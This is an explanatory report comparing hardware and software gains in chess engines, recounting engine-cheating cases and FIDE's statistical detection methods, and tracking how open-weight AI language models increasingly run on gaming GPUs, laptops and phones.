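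Neural-network engines gained less on old machines. Leela Chess Zero reached a rating of about 3000 on a 200 MHz Pentium, but Stockfish 8 needed only about half the computing power to reach the same rating. Hippke found that Leela fell further behind on slower processors, and some old computers could not have run its larger networks at all.

A desktop with the AMD 5950X, a high-end processor from 2021, ran Stockfish 8 at 71 million positions per second, fewer than Deep Blue's 100 to 200 million. The desktop was still a far stronger player, so its advantage came from software. Hardware progress made a similar search speed possible on a processor costing less than $1,000 instead of a supercomputer.

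### Matching the champion of 1995

Christiano used Hippke's data to compare a modern engine, Stockfish 8, with Fritz, the program that won the 1995 world computer championship. He chose Stockfish 8 because it has no neural network, so its strength does not depend on heavy computing for training. He estimated that modern software would have let a team win the championship with about a fiftieth of the winner's computing power. Modern hardware would have let the team win for well under a thousandth of the cost.

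Software's factor of 50 is 5.6 doublings and hardware's factor of 1,000 is ten, so software contributed at most 36% of the total doublings. Hippke's processor speeds suggest a lower share of 30%, because the number of positions searched per second grew about 11,500-fold, or 13.5 doublings, from the 1995 Pentium to the 2021 AMD.

Software matters much more if the goal is to match a modern engine. Christiano concluded that old programs basically cannot be scaled up to that level. Hippke (2021) tested this in *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* with Rebel 6, one of the strongest programs of the 1990s. Rebel 6 ran on a modern computer and lost all 1,000 games against Stockfish 14.

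A score of zero is not enough to calculate the rating gap. Rebel 6 had a rating of 2415 on a 90 MHz Pentium, 1,129 points below Stockfish 13 (the list did not yet include version 14). Hippke wrote that only one game in 2,199 would be a draw at that gap, but the Elo formula gives about one in 330. Version 14 was slightly stronger, but Rebel should still have drawn two or three games even if the faster computer had not helped it. Rebel also played through an adaptor that used some of its time, so the match is poor evidence of how well old software can use new hardware.

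At this level, it is hard to estimate how much extra computing power would close a gap between two engines, because the answer depends on how many points each doubling of speed adds. Computer Chess Index (2026), which tests every version of Stockfish on the same processor, puts version 18 ahead of version 8 by 348 points in one-minute games. By a rough calculation, Stockfish 8 would need about 27 times as much computing power to close that gap if each doubling were worth 73 points, the average in the developers' eightfold test. It would need about 30 million times as much if each were worth only 14 points, the figure at the top of Hippke's table.

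### Old engines on new computers

Hippke had more success with Stockfish 3, released in 2013, and Stockfish 13, released in 2021. For each year, Hippke chose a good desktop processor costing less than $1,000. The 2013 processor ran Stockfish at 10 million positions per second and the 2021 processor ran it at 78 million, about eight times as fast.

Stockfish 3 needed about 32 times as much computing power (uncertainty range 30 to 35) to play as well as Stockfish 13. With eight times as much computing power, Stockfish 3 gained 189 rating points. An independent engine list put the gap between the two versions at 379 points, and the Stockfish team's matches between its own versions put it at 631. The 189-point gain is about 50% of the first estimate and 30% of the second, and Hippke concluded that hardware explained 30% to 50% of the progress.

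| Way of measuring | Hardware | Software | Hardware as a fraction of software | Hardware's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points, engine list | 189 | 379 | 50% | 33% |
| Points, Stockfish self-play | 189 | 631 | 30% | 23% |
| Doublings of computing power | 3 | 5 | 60% | 38% |

Hippke calculated these percentages by dividing the hardware gain by the software gap. But both rating gaps compare the two versions on equal hardware, so they leave out the gain from the faster processor. Hardware's share of all progress is the hardware gain divided by the sum of the hardware and software gains. Calculated this way, Hippke's range falls from 30–50% to 23–33%.

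The doublings are more reliable because they don't depend on ratings from different sources being comparable. According to the engine list, the first three doublings closed 189 of the 379 points, or 63 points each. The last two would have closed the other 190, or 95 each. Gains should shrink as an engine gets faster, so these ratings cannot be entirely consistent with the matches. Using the self-play gap instead, the last two doublings would have to be worth 221 points each.

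Before running the experiment, Hippke predicted that software would account for about 70% of the gain. The prediction was close to the eventual result, but the arithmetic was wrong. Hippke assumed that computing power had grown 400-fold in eight years and that each doubling added 70 points, and calculated a hardware gain of 375 points. A 400-fold increase is 8.6 doublings, which would add 605 points. A gain of 375 points requires only about a 41-fold increase, and the processors Hippke later compared differed by a factor of eight.

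Better software also outweighed faster hardware in a 2014 match, when Komodo 8 on a phone beat Deep Shredder 10, which was eight years older, on a desktop 50 times as fast (5.6 doublings). The match lasted only six games. Silver also cites a 507-point gap between Komodo 8 and Shredder 9 on an engine list. Silver's article was published by ChessBase, which sells Komodo.

### Does the result hold in longer games?

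Hippke tested only games of 30 seconds or less and expected longer games to give the same result. A newer experiment by Stockfish's developers suggests otherwise. They played version 14, from 2021, against version 17, from 2024, and gave the older engine more and more time. Each match had 71,680 games, and the engines also received a little extra time for every move:

| Time for Stockfish 17 | Time for Stockfish 14 | Version 17's lead, unbalanced openings | Version 17's lead, balanced openings |
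|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 10 seconds | 165 | 108 |
| 10 seconds | 40 seconds | 42 | 11 |
| 10 seconds | 60 seconds | 7 | −5 |
| 10 seconds | 80 seconds | −18 | −15 |
| 1 minute | 1 minute | 164 | 72 |
| 1 minute | 4 minutes | 88 | 19 |
| 1 minute | 6 minutes | 63 | 12 |
| 1 minute | 8 minutes | 46 | 7 |

In the ten-second games, version 14 needed about six times as much thinking time to match its opponent. In the one-minute games, it was still behind with eight times as much, and the developers estimated by extrapolation that it would need 16 times. The same software improvement was therefore equivalent to 2.6 doublings of speed in the fast games and about four in the longer ones. If Stockfish 3 and 13 follow the same pattern, Hippke's factor of 32 is too low for games at tournament speed.

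Software progress can look smaller in longer games when it is measured in rating points. Computer Chess Index puts Stockfish 18 ahead of Stockfish 8 by 521 points in eight-second games, 348 in one-minute games and 356 in games of about two and a half minutes. This does not contradict the developers' result, because each doubling adds fewer points in longer games, so a smaller lead can take more doublings to overcome.

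The developers did not compare hardware from 2021 and 2024. If desktop processors kept improving at the rate Hippke measured, they became about 2.3 times faster between the two versions. Software would then account for 68% of the doublings in fast games and 77% in longer ones, compared with 62% for Stockfish 3 and 13.

The size of these matches is a major advantage. Stockfish's developers say that measuring small differences between top engines typically takes tens of thousands of games. Hippke, who published the work as forum posts, considered 100 games the minimum for a useful result. But versions 14 and 17 are only three years apart. Nobody seems to have run Christiano's full test with a 1990s engine on both old and new machines, so his 50-fold estimate still depends largely on Hippke's data.

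### Why do historical studies give hardware more credit?

Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, collected historical data on game playing, logic problems, factoring large numbers, physics simulations, scheduling and other optimisation problems, and machine learning. She found that gains from better algorithms were roughly 50% to 100% as large as gains from hardware, so algorithms accounted for roughly a third to half of the total.

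Chess programs had gained about 50 rating points a year over four decades, and Grace thought hardware accounted for about half. She called the estimates very noisy. For example, one older book reported that each extra ply added about 200 points between 1978 and 1989. If faster hardware had produced all those plies, software would have made almost no progress in 11 years, which Grace considered implausible. She also noted that Rybka 4.1 was rated about 210 points above the 2006 version on equivalent hardware.

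In Go, Grace again attributed about half of the progress to hardware. She found that a sixfold increase in speed added about 260 points in the middle of the range, or 100 per doubling, and less at higher levels. In one of the experiments she used, MoGo, then a leading program, played about as well with 64 simulated games per move as the weaker program FatMan did with 1,024. Her report came out before neural networks transformed computer Go.

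Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, gave computing power a much larger role in chess. (The first author is Neil Thompson of MIT, not Ken Thompson, who built Belle.) They collected ratings and computing power for programs from different years and fitted a line to each set:

| | Chess | Go |
|---|---|---|
| Programs in the comparison | 31 | 104 |
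| Gain from ten times the computing power | 242 points | 246 points |
| Gain per doubling | 73 points | 74 points |
| Variation in ratings explained by computing power | 88% | 49% |

The 88% is the share of the variation in chess ratings that computing power statistically explains, which can differ from the share of the improvement that hardware produced. If computers doubled in speed every year, adding 40 points, and programmers found improvements worth another 40, ratings would rise by 80 points with each doubling. A line would fit these results perfectly, so computing power would appear to explain 100% of the variation, although it produced only half of the gain. Controlled matches avoid this problem because they change only the engine or only the hardware.

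Thompson and colleagues partly acknowledge this by saying that the contribution of computing power includes the algorithm changes needed to use it. They also argue that the causal link is real, because engineers have tested what extra computing power does and have paid heavily to get it. Ken Thompson's and Hippke's experiments support that argument, but they do not justify crediting hardware with software improvements made in the same years.

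The study adds to the problem by measuring computing power in chess as positions searched per second, which depends on the program as well as the machine. An engine appears to have better hardware if its code is faster, and worse hardware if it spends longer evaluating each position.

The fitted line predicts a rating of about 2120 for Pocket Fritz 4, which searched 20,000 positions per second. The phone probably played at about 2800, almost 700 points higher. For Deep Blue, which searched 200 million positions per second, the line predicts 3087, higher than any reasonable estimate of its strength. Software can therefore matter as much as a speed difference of several powers of ten.

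The Go data can suggest a hardware share of 49% or about 85%, depending on whether the share is taken from the weaker fit or calculated from growth rates. Thompson and colleagues found that Go programs' computing power grew by about 95% a year from 1990. At 246 rating points per tenfold increase, that growth would add about 71 points a year, or about 85% of the average annual gain of 84 points, although that average covers a longer period. Neither method isolates hardware's contribution, because both include the effect of better algorithms introduced as computers became faster, such as Monte Carlo tree search in 2006.

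The computing figures for Go also need careful interpretation. To compare AlphaGo with Deep Blue, Thompson and colleagues added the 48 TPUs of the version that beat Lee Sedol to the 1,920 CPUs and 280 GPUs of an earlier hardware test, but no version is known to have used all this hardware at once.

### Computing power inside better software

Most of these comparisons count only the compute used during play, although developers use far more to create an engine. Hippke compared Stockfish 3 with Stockfish 13 on equal hardware. Only Stockfish 13 has a trained neural network, so the benefit of that training counted as software progress.

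Stockfish 12's switch to neural-network evaluation provides an estimate of the size of this effect. On Computer Chess Index, version 12 gained 168 points over version 11 in the fastest games and 90 in the slowest. Those gains are about a third of the total improvement from version 8 to version 18 in fast games and about a quarter in slow ones. They are an upper estimate for the switch itself, because version 12 included other improvements, but they exclude what later versions gained from further training.

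A reader of Christiano's question made a stronger version of this argument about Go. The reader reported that KataGo could reach 5 dan on the Online Go Server using one processor core and a single visit per move, while old programs could not reach that level even on large clusters. Although software appears to account for the gain when both run on equal hardware, the reader credited newer hardware because training such a network on the processors of 20 years earlier would have been impractical. Christiano replied that the computation needed for training does not make progress in neural networks unrelated to progress in other software.

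Training can also become more efficient through software, as with KataGo's roughly 50-fold saving in Go and Pluribus's roughly 1,200-fold saving in poker.

Engines without neural networks also benefit from large computers during development. Stockfish's developers test each change to the code by running thousands of fast games. Faster computers let them test more ideas and measure smaller improvements, even if the finished engine runs on an old phone.

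Endgame tables also store computation done in advance, but they now make little difference. Hippke estimated that tables for positions with up to seven pieces were worth about 50 points. In the Stockfish developers' tests, tables for up to six pieces added about 16 points to versions 8 to 11 and less than three to version 15. The newer engines presumably play most of those endings well without the tables.

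In 2025, chess programmers were still arguing about how to separate the effects of hardware and software. In *The future of computer chess*, smatovic (2025) thought the two had evolved together and could not be separated. Another member in the discussion pointed out that programmers could now use modern computers to tune all the settings of the best engine from an earlier period. The tuned engine would beat every old engine on the original hardware. This would count as software progress, although nobody in that earlier period had enough computing power to do the tuning.

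The discussion also covered the 6502, an 8-bit processor used in early home computers. smatovic had written a chess program in C for a 6502-based Atari, but it searched very slowly. smatovic still expected that a skilled programmer could fit a simple modern evaluation function and a better search into 64 kilobytes of memory and beat all the classic programs for that processor.

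## What happened once anyone could carry a superhuman chess engine?

Some players began to cheat with engines, and tournament organisers and chess websites had to find ways to stop them. Stockfish is free, its code is public, and a phone can run it offline at a level far above any human's. Nobody can switch off the copies people have already downloaded or see who is using them. Chess authorities therefore try to control where people use engines by keeping devices out of the playing hall, searching players, analysing their moves and banning the people they catch.

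### Grandmasters with phones

Three grandmasters have lost their titles for using a device during play. The ruling on the most recent case, FIDE's *Alleged cheating at the Spanish Team Championship* (2025), compares all three:

| Player | Year | What FIDE found | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaioz Nigalidze | 2015 | He analysed a game in progress with an engine on an iPod | Three-year ban, title revoked |
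| Igor Rausis | 2019 | He cheated several times, and confessed | Six-year ban, title revoked |
| Kirill Shevchenko | 2024 | He used a phone in a toilet during a game | Three-year ban with one year suspended, title revoked |

Shevchenko's opponents had suspected him from the start of the tournament. The arbiters (chess referees) watched him and saw that he kept returning to one toilet cubicle. On 13 October 2024 someone found a phone in a toilet, with a handwritten request not to touch it because a guest needed to answer it at night. Shevchenko admitted leaving the board several times during his game against Francisco Vallejo Pons to open the Lichess chess app.

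Even with a confession, Kirill Shevchenko's case took ten months to settle. The first panel banned him but let him keep his title because it could not be certain that he had used the phone to gain an advantage, according to ChessBase's *Ethics Commission sanctions Kirill Shevchenko with a ban of three years* (2025). FIDE's Fair Play Commission appealed, arguing that the rules treat attempted cheating as cheating because players caught with a device tend to deny having used it, and the denial is hard to disprove. The appeal panel agreed and revoked the title. It also refused to treat the clumsiness of the plan as mitigating, since that would suggest that only sophisticated cheating matters. It gave no weight to a claim about a second phone because nobody had produced evidence of one. The active part of the ban ended on 18 October 2026, according to the dates FIDE (2025) published.

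FIDE's code allows bans from one month to 15 years, or for life in exceptional cases. Earlier panels banned one player for a year for using chess software on his phone, and two others for two years each. We can't infer much from these cases about how common cheating is, since they include only people who were caught.

### The Carlsen–Niemann dispute

On 4 September 2022 Magnus Carlsen, then world champion, lost to the American teenager Hans Niemann at the Sinquefield Cup in St Louis. Carlsen withdrew from the tournament the next day. Later that month he wrote that he believed Niemann had cheated more, and more recently, than Niemann had publicly admitted. Niemann had admitted to cheating online when he was 12 and 16, but denied ever cheating in person. Mezrich (2026) opens his account of the affair, *Checkmate*, with Carlsen's loss.

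Chess.com, the largest chess website, published a 72-page report that October. It concluded that Niemann had probably cheated in more than 100 online games, some in events with prize money and the latest in 2020. The report called his rise in over-the-board chess unusual and said some of his tournaments deserved a closer look, but it offered no proof that he had cheated in any of them. Kenneth Regan, whose statistical test FIDE uses, examined his recent over-the-board games and found no evidence of cheating.

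Niemann sued Carlsen, Chess.com and others for $100 million. A federal judge dismissed the case in June 2023, and the two sides settled that August. Chess.com let Niemann play on its site again but stood by its report. Carlsen acknowledged there was no conclusive evidence that Niemann had cheated in their game. In December 2023 FIDE fined Carlsen €10,000 for withdrawing from the tournament without a valid reason but cleared him of making a reckless accusation.

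The online findings and the over-the-board suspicion rest on very different evidence. Chess.com had hundreds of online games and could examine technical data from its own site. For the game in St Louis, it had only the moves, with no device, witness or signal. Past cheating online may make a person more likely to cheat elsewhere, but it doesn't show that they cheated on a particular day.

### How many accounts do websites close?

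Online players play at home, often with an engine on the same computer. Chess.com told *The Guardian* in October 2020 that it had banned 5,000 to 6,000 players a month for cheating in 2019 and almost 17,000 in August 2020. Some of the increase came from the site's growth during the pandemic, when it had 12 million new users so far in 2020, compared with 6.5 million in all of 2019. Chess.com wrote in its 2022 report that four players ranked in the world's top 100 had confessed to cheating.

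The number of accounts closed for cheating is a poor measure of how much cheating occurs. It leaves out cheaters the site missed, and may count the same person more than once if they open a new account. The number can also rise because detection has improved. The website normally decides on a closure itself, without a hearing like the one Shevchenko received.

### How does a statistical test find a cheat?

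Counting how often a player chooses the engine's favourite move is not enough, because some of those moves are obvious. Almost everyone recaptures a queen. In a quiet position with five moves of nearly equal value, a strong player will often choose a different one from the engine. Regan's method takes this into account. An engine scores the possible moves in each position, and a model trained on past games estimates how likely a player of a given rating is to choose each one. Adding up the probabilities for the engine's first choices gives the expected number of matches. The z-score measures how far the actual number is above or below it:

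z = (actual matches − expected matches) / standard deviation

The standard deviation is the typical size of a chance difference.

A disputed game from 2009 shows why the expected number matters. Shakhriyar Mamedyarov, rated 2724, lost in 21 moves to Igor Kurnosov, rated 2602, at the Aeroflot Open in Moscow. He complained that Kurnosov's moves matched the first choices of the engine Rybka and that his opponent kept leaving the board. Witnesses said Kurnosov had gone outside to smoke. Regan found that nine of Kurnosov's last ten moves did match Rybka. But the position was so forcing that his model expected 8.35 matches from any player rated above 2700, with a standard deviation of 1.12. The z-score is therefore

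(9 − 8.35) / 1.12 = 0.58

which is an ordinary result. The figure would be slightly higher for a player rated 2602. Mamedyarov matched only four of his own ten moves, about three fewer than expected, and those mistakes help explain why he lost so quickly.

Ten moves is a very small sample, so the test works better on a whole tournament. Suppose an honest player makes 300 moves that count toward the test and has a 57% chance of matching the engine on each. The expected number of matches is 171, with a standard deviation of about 8.6. A z-score of 4 would require 206 matches, or 69% of the moves.

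A player who used an engine for just one move in each of nine games would add only about four matches to the expected total and raise the z-score by less than 0.5, even if all nine moves were certain to match. But one good move at a critical moment can decide a game, so a normal z-score is weak evidence of innocence, and arbiters still have to look for devices.

FIDE uses the method in two stages, screening and the full test (Regan, 2025, *Prof. Regan's statistical system explained*). Screening scores each performance on a scale where 50 is normal and every five points is one standard deviation. Officials may look further into a complaint if the player's score is above 60, and may order a full test if there is also evidence that doesn't come from an engine. The screening report also covers the opponents' moves. When a player beats several people rated 300 points higher, the report often shows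 that those opponents made more mistakes than usual.

### Why a score of 4 can be innocent

A screening score of 70, equivalent to a z-score of 4, is a one-in-30,000 event for an honest player, as Regan points out. It is tempting to conclude that a player with this score has only a one-in-30,000 chance of being innocent. But the number of people tested also matters. Among 100,000 honest performances, about three will score this high by luck:

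100,000 / 30,000 ≈ 3.3

How many of the flagged players are guilty depends on how many people cheat. The table assumes 100,000 performances and a test that catches half of all cheats:

| Performances that involve cheating | Cheats flagged | Honest players flagged | Chance that a flagged player cheated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 5 | 3.3 | 60% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 50 | 3.3 | 94% |
| 1 in 100 | 500 | 3.3 | 99.3% |

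The same score is much stronger evidence in a setting where cheating is common. FIDE's *AC Regulations 2022* (2022) therefore sets separate thresholds for online and over-the-board chess. When there is no other evidence, the over-the-board threshold is a z-score of 5, which happens by chance about once in 3.5 million performances. FIDE chose the online threshold so that the odds against fair play would be about 1,000 to 1, after allowing for how often people cheat online. It describes the over-the-board threshold as similarly placed. For those odds to hold over the board, about one performance in 3,500 would have to involve cheating that the test could detect, because 3,500,000 / 3,500 = 1,000.

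Thresholds have varied. FIDE's undated *Annex 7.8.2* uses 4.25, a score that about one honest performance in 94,000 would reach. Above it, officials presume that the player cheated unless the player can prove otherwise on the balance of probabilities. Under FIDE's *Fair Play Regulations* (2024), officials also presume cheating above the official threshold, even from a single game. An innocent player has few ways to prove that no engine was involved, so it is important to set the threshold high enough.

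A z-score of 2.5 can support other evidence, such as a hidden phone, but is far too low to use alone, because about 620 in every 100,000 honest performances would reach it. An honest player who took eight independent tests would have about a 5% chance of reaching it at least once. In Shevchenko's case, three of eight tests on the game against Vallejo Pons reached 2.5, but the Fair Play Commission accepted that it could not select one game and ignore the less suspicious results. It also argued that the tests did not clear him, and the panel relied on the phone, his behaviour and his confession.

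The standard of proof in cheating cases is "comfortable satisfaction", which FIDE's 2022 rules equate with 99% to 99.9% confidence. At 99%, one in 100 convicted players would be innocent.

### What does it take to secure a playing hall?

FIDE's rules forbid players to carry a phone or other unapproved electronic device in the playing venue. A player found with one loses the game, whether or not it was switched on, so the arbiter does not have to prove what the player did with it. Organisers may also search players or scan them for metal and radio signals. FIDE banned one player for a year for refusing a scan, without finding that he had cheated.

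Delayed broadcasts make it harder for an accomplice watching online to help a player, because the accomplice needs the current position to run an engine on it. If the broadcast is 15 minutes behind, as it was at the Sinquefield Cup after Carlsen withdrew, the advice will often come too late. A delay can't stop someone in the room from passing on the moves, or stop a player from using a device they already have.

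These measures have drawbacks. FIDE's *Annex 34*, in its 2014 proposals for personal searches, acknowledged that players would have to give up some convenience and privacy. Spectators lose live coverage. A weekend tournament in a school hall may not be able to afford scanners and extra arbiters. Arbiters have to treat toilet visits as potentially suspicious, even though games can last for hours and some players need to go often for medical reasons.

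Wearable devices make searching players harder. In October 2026 a developer demonstrated a system that uses the camera in Meta's Ray-Ban smart glasses to read a chessboard and Stockfish to suggest moves in real time. IBTimes UK's *'Ruined Chess for Everyone'* (2026) describes it as an experiment that could help people train but also raises concerns about undetectable cheating. There is no known case of a player using it in a tournament. The system relies on an existing engine, but the glasses make it easier and less conspicuous to enter the position, which Shevchenko had to leave the board to do.

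Arbiters can't ban all glasses, because many players need them to see the board. Antizuck, a $3 phone app that reached third place among paid iPhone apps in the summer of 2026, tries to detect smart glasses from their Bluetooth signals. *The Viral Smart Glasses-Sniffing App Is Informative, but Anticlimactic* (Pero, 2026) found that the app recognised a pair of Ray-Ban Meta glasses but worked only some of the time. A tournament would need a more reliable method, such as inspecting glasses by hand at the door. That is feasible for ten players at an elite event but slow for several hundred at an open one.

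### The harm of false accusations

Now that any player might have an engine, honest players can no longer easily prove that they earned a good result. FIDE treats a reckless or clearly unfounded accusation of cheating as a serious offence.

The most prominent cheating dispute involves Vladimir Kramnik, the former world champion who lost to Deep Fritz in 2006. He publicly accused several players of cheating online or voiced suspicions about them. One was Daniel Naroditsky, an American grandmaster known for his teaching videos, who denied it. No evidence has established that Naroditsky cheated. In his last livestream, he said that since the accusations, "if I start doing well, people assume the worst of intentions", according to ABC News' *Chess federation suspends former world champion who accused Naroditsky of cheating* (2026).

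Naroditsky died in October 2025, aged 29. A toxicology report found that an accidental overdose had caused an abnormal heartbeat. Some people on social media blamed Kramnik, who called the death a tragedy and objected to what he described as a cynical campaign to link him to it.

In July 2026 FIDE banned Kramnik for two years, with the second year suspended, and ordered him to do 12 months of unpaid service for the chess community. Its ethics commission found that his statements about Naroditsky, the Czech grandmaster David Navara and others amounted to cyberbullying, psychological abuse and unjustified public accusation. It dismissed other charges, including that he had damaged FIDE's reputation. The commission did not decide whether his method of detecting cheats was sound, because he had not fully disclosed it. Kramnik called the verdict unlawful and appealed. РИА Новости's *Стала известна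 дата слушаний в CAS по апелляции Крамника на решение FIDE* (2026) reports that the Court of Arbitration for Sport scheduled a hearing for 4 December 2026. He is also suing FIDE in Lausanne for about $675,000.

Online records make it easy to find results that look impossible. A grandmaster who plays 50,000 fast games online and wins 90% of them has only about a 0.9% chance (0.9^45) of winning any particular 45 games in a row. But a streak can start after any of the 5,000 games the player fails to win, so the player should have about 44 streaks of at least 45 wins. Someone who calculates the probability of one streak without considering how many chances there were for it to occur will accuse honest players. Similarly, a z-score of 4 turns up about three times in 100,000 performances by chance.

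FIDE wants players to report their suspicions confidentially so that officials can check them first. This protects the accused, but it also means the public often cannot tell whether anyone is investigating. Carlsen and Kramnik both went public with their suspicions instead. The confidential system depends on players believing that officials will act on their reports.

### Can the same approach work outside chess?

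Chess tournaments survived without controls on who could have an engine because their officials have unusual advantages. Players arrive at a known place and time and agree to be searched because they want to play. Every move is recorded, so officials can check it for engine use years later. They can also ban players or take away their titles, which matters to professionals. Nobody knows how much cheating goes undetected, so the claim that these measures work rests partly on how hard it is to use a device unnoticed in a supervised room.

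Cheating is harder to control online, where there is no arbiter in the room. A chess website can't search a player's home, so it has to rely on the moves, technical data and the threat of closing an account, which a casual player can replace in minutes. Important online events use cameras and screen sharing to try to recreate the supervision of a playing hall. Online poker rooms have a similar problem with players who consult a program during a hand.

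Many harmful uses of software have no supervised setting like a chess playing hall. A person who uses a downloaded program to commit fraud or break into computers doesn't register for an event, accept a search or submit a record of each step. The victim may discover the harm only after it is done, and the culprit may be in a country where the victim's authorities have no power. Chess officials can also compare a suspect's moves with thousands of games by honest players of the same rating, but fraud investigators often have no such baseline.

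Some of these harms depend on a step that someone can supervise. A bank can delay a suspicious transfer, and a school can hold an exam in a room without phones. Where there is no such step, the chess approach can do little once the program is on everyone's computer.

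## Are general AI models moving onto consumer hardware in the same way?

General AI models are reaching home computers much faster than chess programs did. In 2025, language models that fit on one gaming graphics card matched the best models from 6 to 12 months earlier on standard tests. They still trailed the newest models, which were also improving.

Only open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, can run at home. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The computation this takes is called inference compute, the equivalent of playing compute in games.

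### One gaming GPU in 2025

In August 2025 Venkat Somala and Luke Emberson of the research group Epoch AI compared the best open-weight models that fit on Nvidia's top gaming card with the best models of any kind. They fitted a trend line to each group's scores and measured the average distance between the lines:

| Test | What it measures | Average lag |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 7.4 months |
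| MMLU-Pro | Questions from many academic subjects | 7.3 months |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | A combination of tests, including the two above | 6.3 months |
| LM Arena | People's votes between two models' answers | 12.4 months |

Somala and Emberson warn that developers of small models are more likely to optimise them for specific benchmarks, so the lag in everyday use may be somewhat longer. The result from LM Arena, the only one of the four based on people's preferences, fits that warning. In August 2025 GPT-5 had an Elo rating of 1461 there, and the highest-rated small model in the data, Qwen3 30B-A3B, had 1382. By the usual Elo formula, people would prefer GPT-5's answer about 61% of the time.

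Memory decides which models fit. Epoch assumed that each parameter takes 0.54 bytes after compression and that the card also has to hold a cache of the text so far. For a model with 27 billion parameters on an RTX 4090, the sum in gibibytes (GiB, slightly larger than gigabytes) is

13.6 for parameters + 6.6 for the cache + 2.0 for other software = 22.2 GiB

The RTX 4090 has 22.4 GiB of memory. Epoch set the limit on model size at 28 billion parameters for the 4090 and 40 billion for the newer RTX 5090, which cost under $2,500. These limits assume about 8,000 tokens of text. Models that reason before answering can write 20,000 tokens, which would expand the cache to about 15 GiB and cut the 5090's limit to roughly 25 billion parameters.

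### Small models in 2026

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of the group's studies up to October 2026, contains no newer version of this comparison, but other test results allow a rough update.

In April 2026, eight months after OpenAI released GPT-5, two models small enough to run on a MacBook in compressed form matched GPT-5's scores at reduced reasoning effort. Artificial Analysis' *Sub-32B open weights models now offer GPT-5 level intelligence* (2026) gives Alibaba's Qwen3.5 27B a score of 42, equal to GPT-5 at medium effort, and Google's Gemma 4 31B a score of 39, equal to GPT-5 at low effort. Both models did much worse than GPT-5 on a test of factual knowledge, which depends more on a model's size.

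By August, Qwen3.8 27B had reached 52 (Willison, 2026), one point behind GLM-5.2, an open-weight model with 753 billion parameters. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) calculates that the closed model GPT-5.4 had reached GLM-5.2's level 3.4 months before GLM-5.2 came out. OpenAI released GPT-5.4 in early March, so Qwen3.8 27B was about five or six months behind it. This estimate is rough because GLM-5.2's score was 51 in June and 53 in August. The strongest closed model in June, Claude Fable 5, scored 60.

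These scores are weak evidence of how well a model handles agentic tasks, in which it uses tools and works through many steps. The April results on such tasks were encouraging. Qwen3.5 27B scored 55 on Artificial Analysis's agentic index, against 46 for GPT-5 at medium effort. Gemma 4 31B solved 36% of a set of hard computer tasks, against 27% for GPT-5 at low effort.

Artificial Analysis has since changed its main index to include more long tasks, such as software engineering and office work. According to Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.8 27B*, the model scores 20 on the new version, down from 52 on the old one. Because the tests are different, the drop doesn't mean the model got worse, and it can't be used to calculate a lag. The results show how much the model relies on inference compute. Without reasoning, it scores 10 and takes 13 minutes per task, while at its highest setting it takes 29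 minutes. Two newer small models, Qwen4 35B A3B and Inkling 2 Mini, rank above it in Artificial Analysis' *Vergleich kleiner KI-Modelle mit offenen Gewichten (4B-40B)*.

Georgi Gerganov, who created llama.cpp, a popular program for running models at home, used Qwen3.6 27B almost daily in spring 2026 on an RTX 5090 or a Mac. In a comment quoted by Willison (2026), he called it a helpful tool for "small mundane tasks" but "nothing really impressive".

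### How far behind are the largest open-weight models?

The best open-weight models of any size were four months behind the best closed ones in the first five months of 2026, according to Epoch AI. Epoch measured the lag for each day by taking the strongest open-weight model and finding the most recent date when the best closed model was not significantly better. The lag rises to six months if the open-weight model has to score strictly higher than the closed one. An earlier Epoch study found an average lag of three months between January 2023 and October 2025.

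Epoch says the true gap may be larger because open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, and because leading companies don't always release their strongest models.

Open-weight models lagged closed ones in cyber capability by six to seven months in October 2026, when Epoch tested GLM-5.3, the strongest open-weight model at such tasks. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had tested GLM-5.2, the previous version, and found that the lag depended on task length. GLM-5.2 performed about as well as a closed model from four months earlier on narrow tasks, but only as well as one from seven months earlier on longer simulated attacks. AISI had previously measured a lag of six to ten months, so by its tests open-weight models were catching up.

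Few people could run these models at home. GLM-5.3 has about 750 billion parameters, according to Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*. At 0.54 bytes each, the parameters alone would take up about 405 gigabytes and need the memory of 13 RTX 5090s.

### What runs on a phone?

Current phones can run models with a few billion parameters. The smallest versions of Gemma 4, released in April 2026, run entirely offline on a phone and have built-in reasoning and tool use, according to dsebastien's *Kimi K2.6, Qwen, and Gemma 4*.

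A model with four billion parameters takes up about 2.2 gigabytes at 0.54 bytes per parameter. The phone has to read nearly all of the parameters from memory to write each token. If it reads 50 gigabytes per second, for example, it can write at most about 23 tokens per second. That is faster than most people read, but a model that reasons for 20,000 tokens before answering would take over 14 minutes to start its answer.

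It's harder to say how capable these models are. Tunguz, a venture capitalist, writes that Gemma 4 E4B matches GPT-4o, a leading model from May 2024, with 450 times fewer parameters. The claim rests on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems that developers have used since 2021. The factor of 450 is also doubtful because it implies that GPT-4o has about 1.8 trillion parameters. Epoch lists that figure for the older GPT-4, and OpenAI has not published the size of either model.

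In Epoch's 2025 data, whether a model small enough for a phone had overtaken GPT-4o depends on the test. Tencent's Hunyuan 4B, one such model, scored 61 on GPQA-Diamond, compared with 49 for GPT-4o. On MMLU-Pro it scored 52, compared with 74 for GPT-4o.

### Why can the same machine run better models?

On laptops, most of the gain came from the models. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026) tracks the best open-weight model that could run on the most expensive MacBook Pro, which had 128 gigabytes of memory throughout:

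| Date | Model | Total parameters | Used per token | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Llama 3 70B | 70 billion | 70 billion | 10 |
| October 2024 | Qwen 2.5 72B | 72 billion | 72 billion | 16 |
| March 2025 | Llama 3.3 70B | 70 billion | 70 billion | 14 |
| October 2025 | gpt-oss-120B | 117 billion | 5.1 billion | 33 |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 284 billion | 13 billion | 47 |

The essay concludes that the intelligence of these models doubled every 10.7 months. But a score of 20 on the index does not mean twice the intelligence of a score of 10, just as an Elo rating of 2000 does not mean twice the skill of 1000. The jump in 2025 was also probably less sudden than the table suggests, because the March entry is weaker than the one before it and the table leaves out QwQ-32B, a reasoning model released that month. In Epoch's data, QwQ-32B scored 48 on an older version of the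 index, almost the same as the 49 scored by OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B, which was released five months later.

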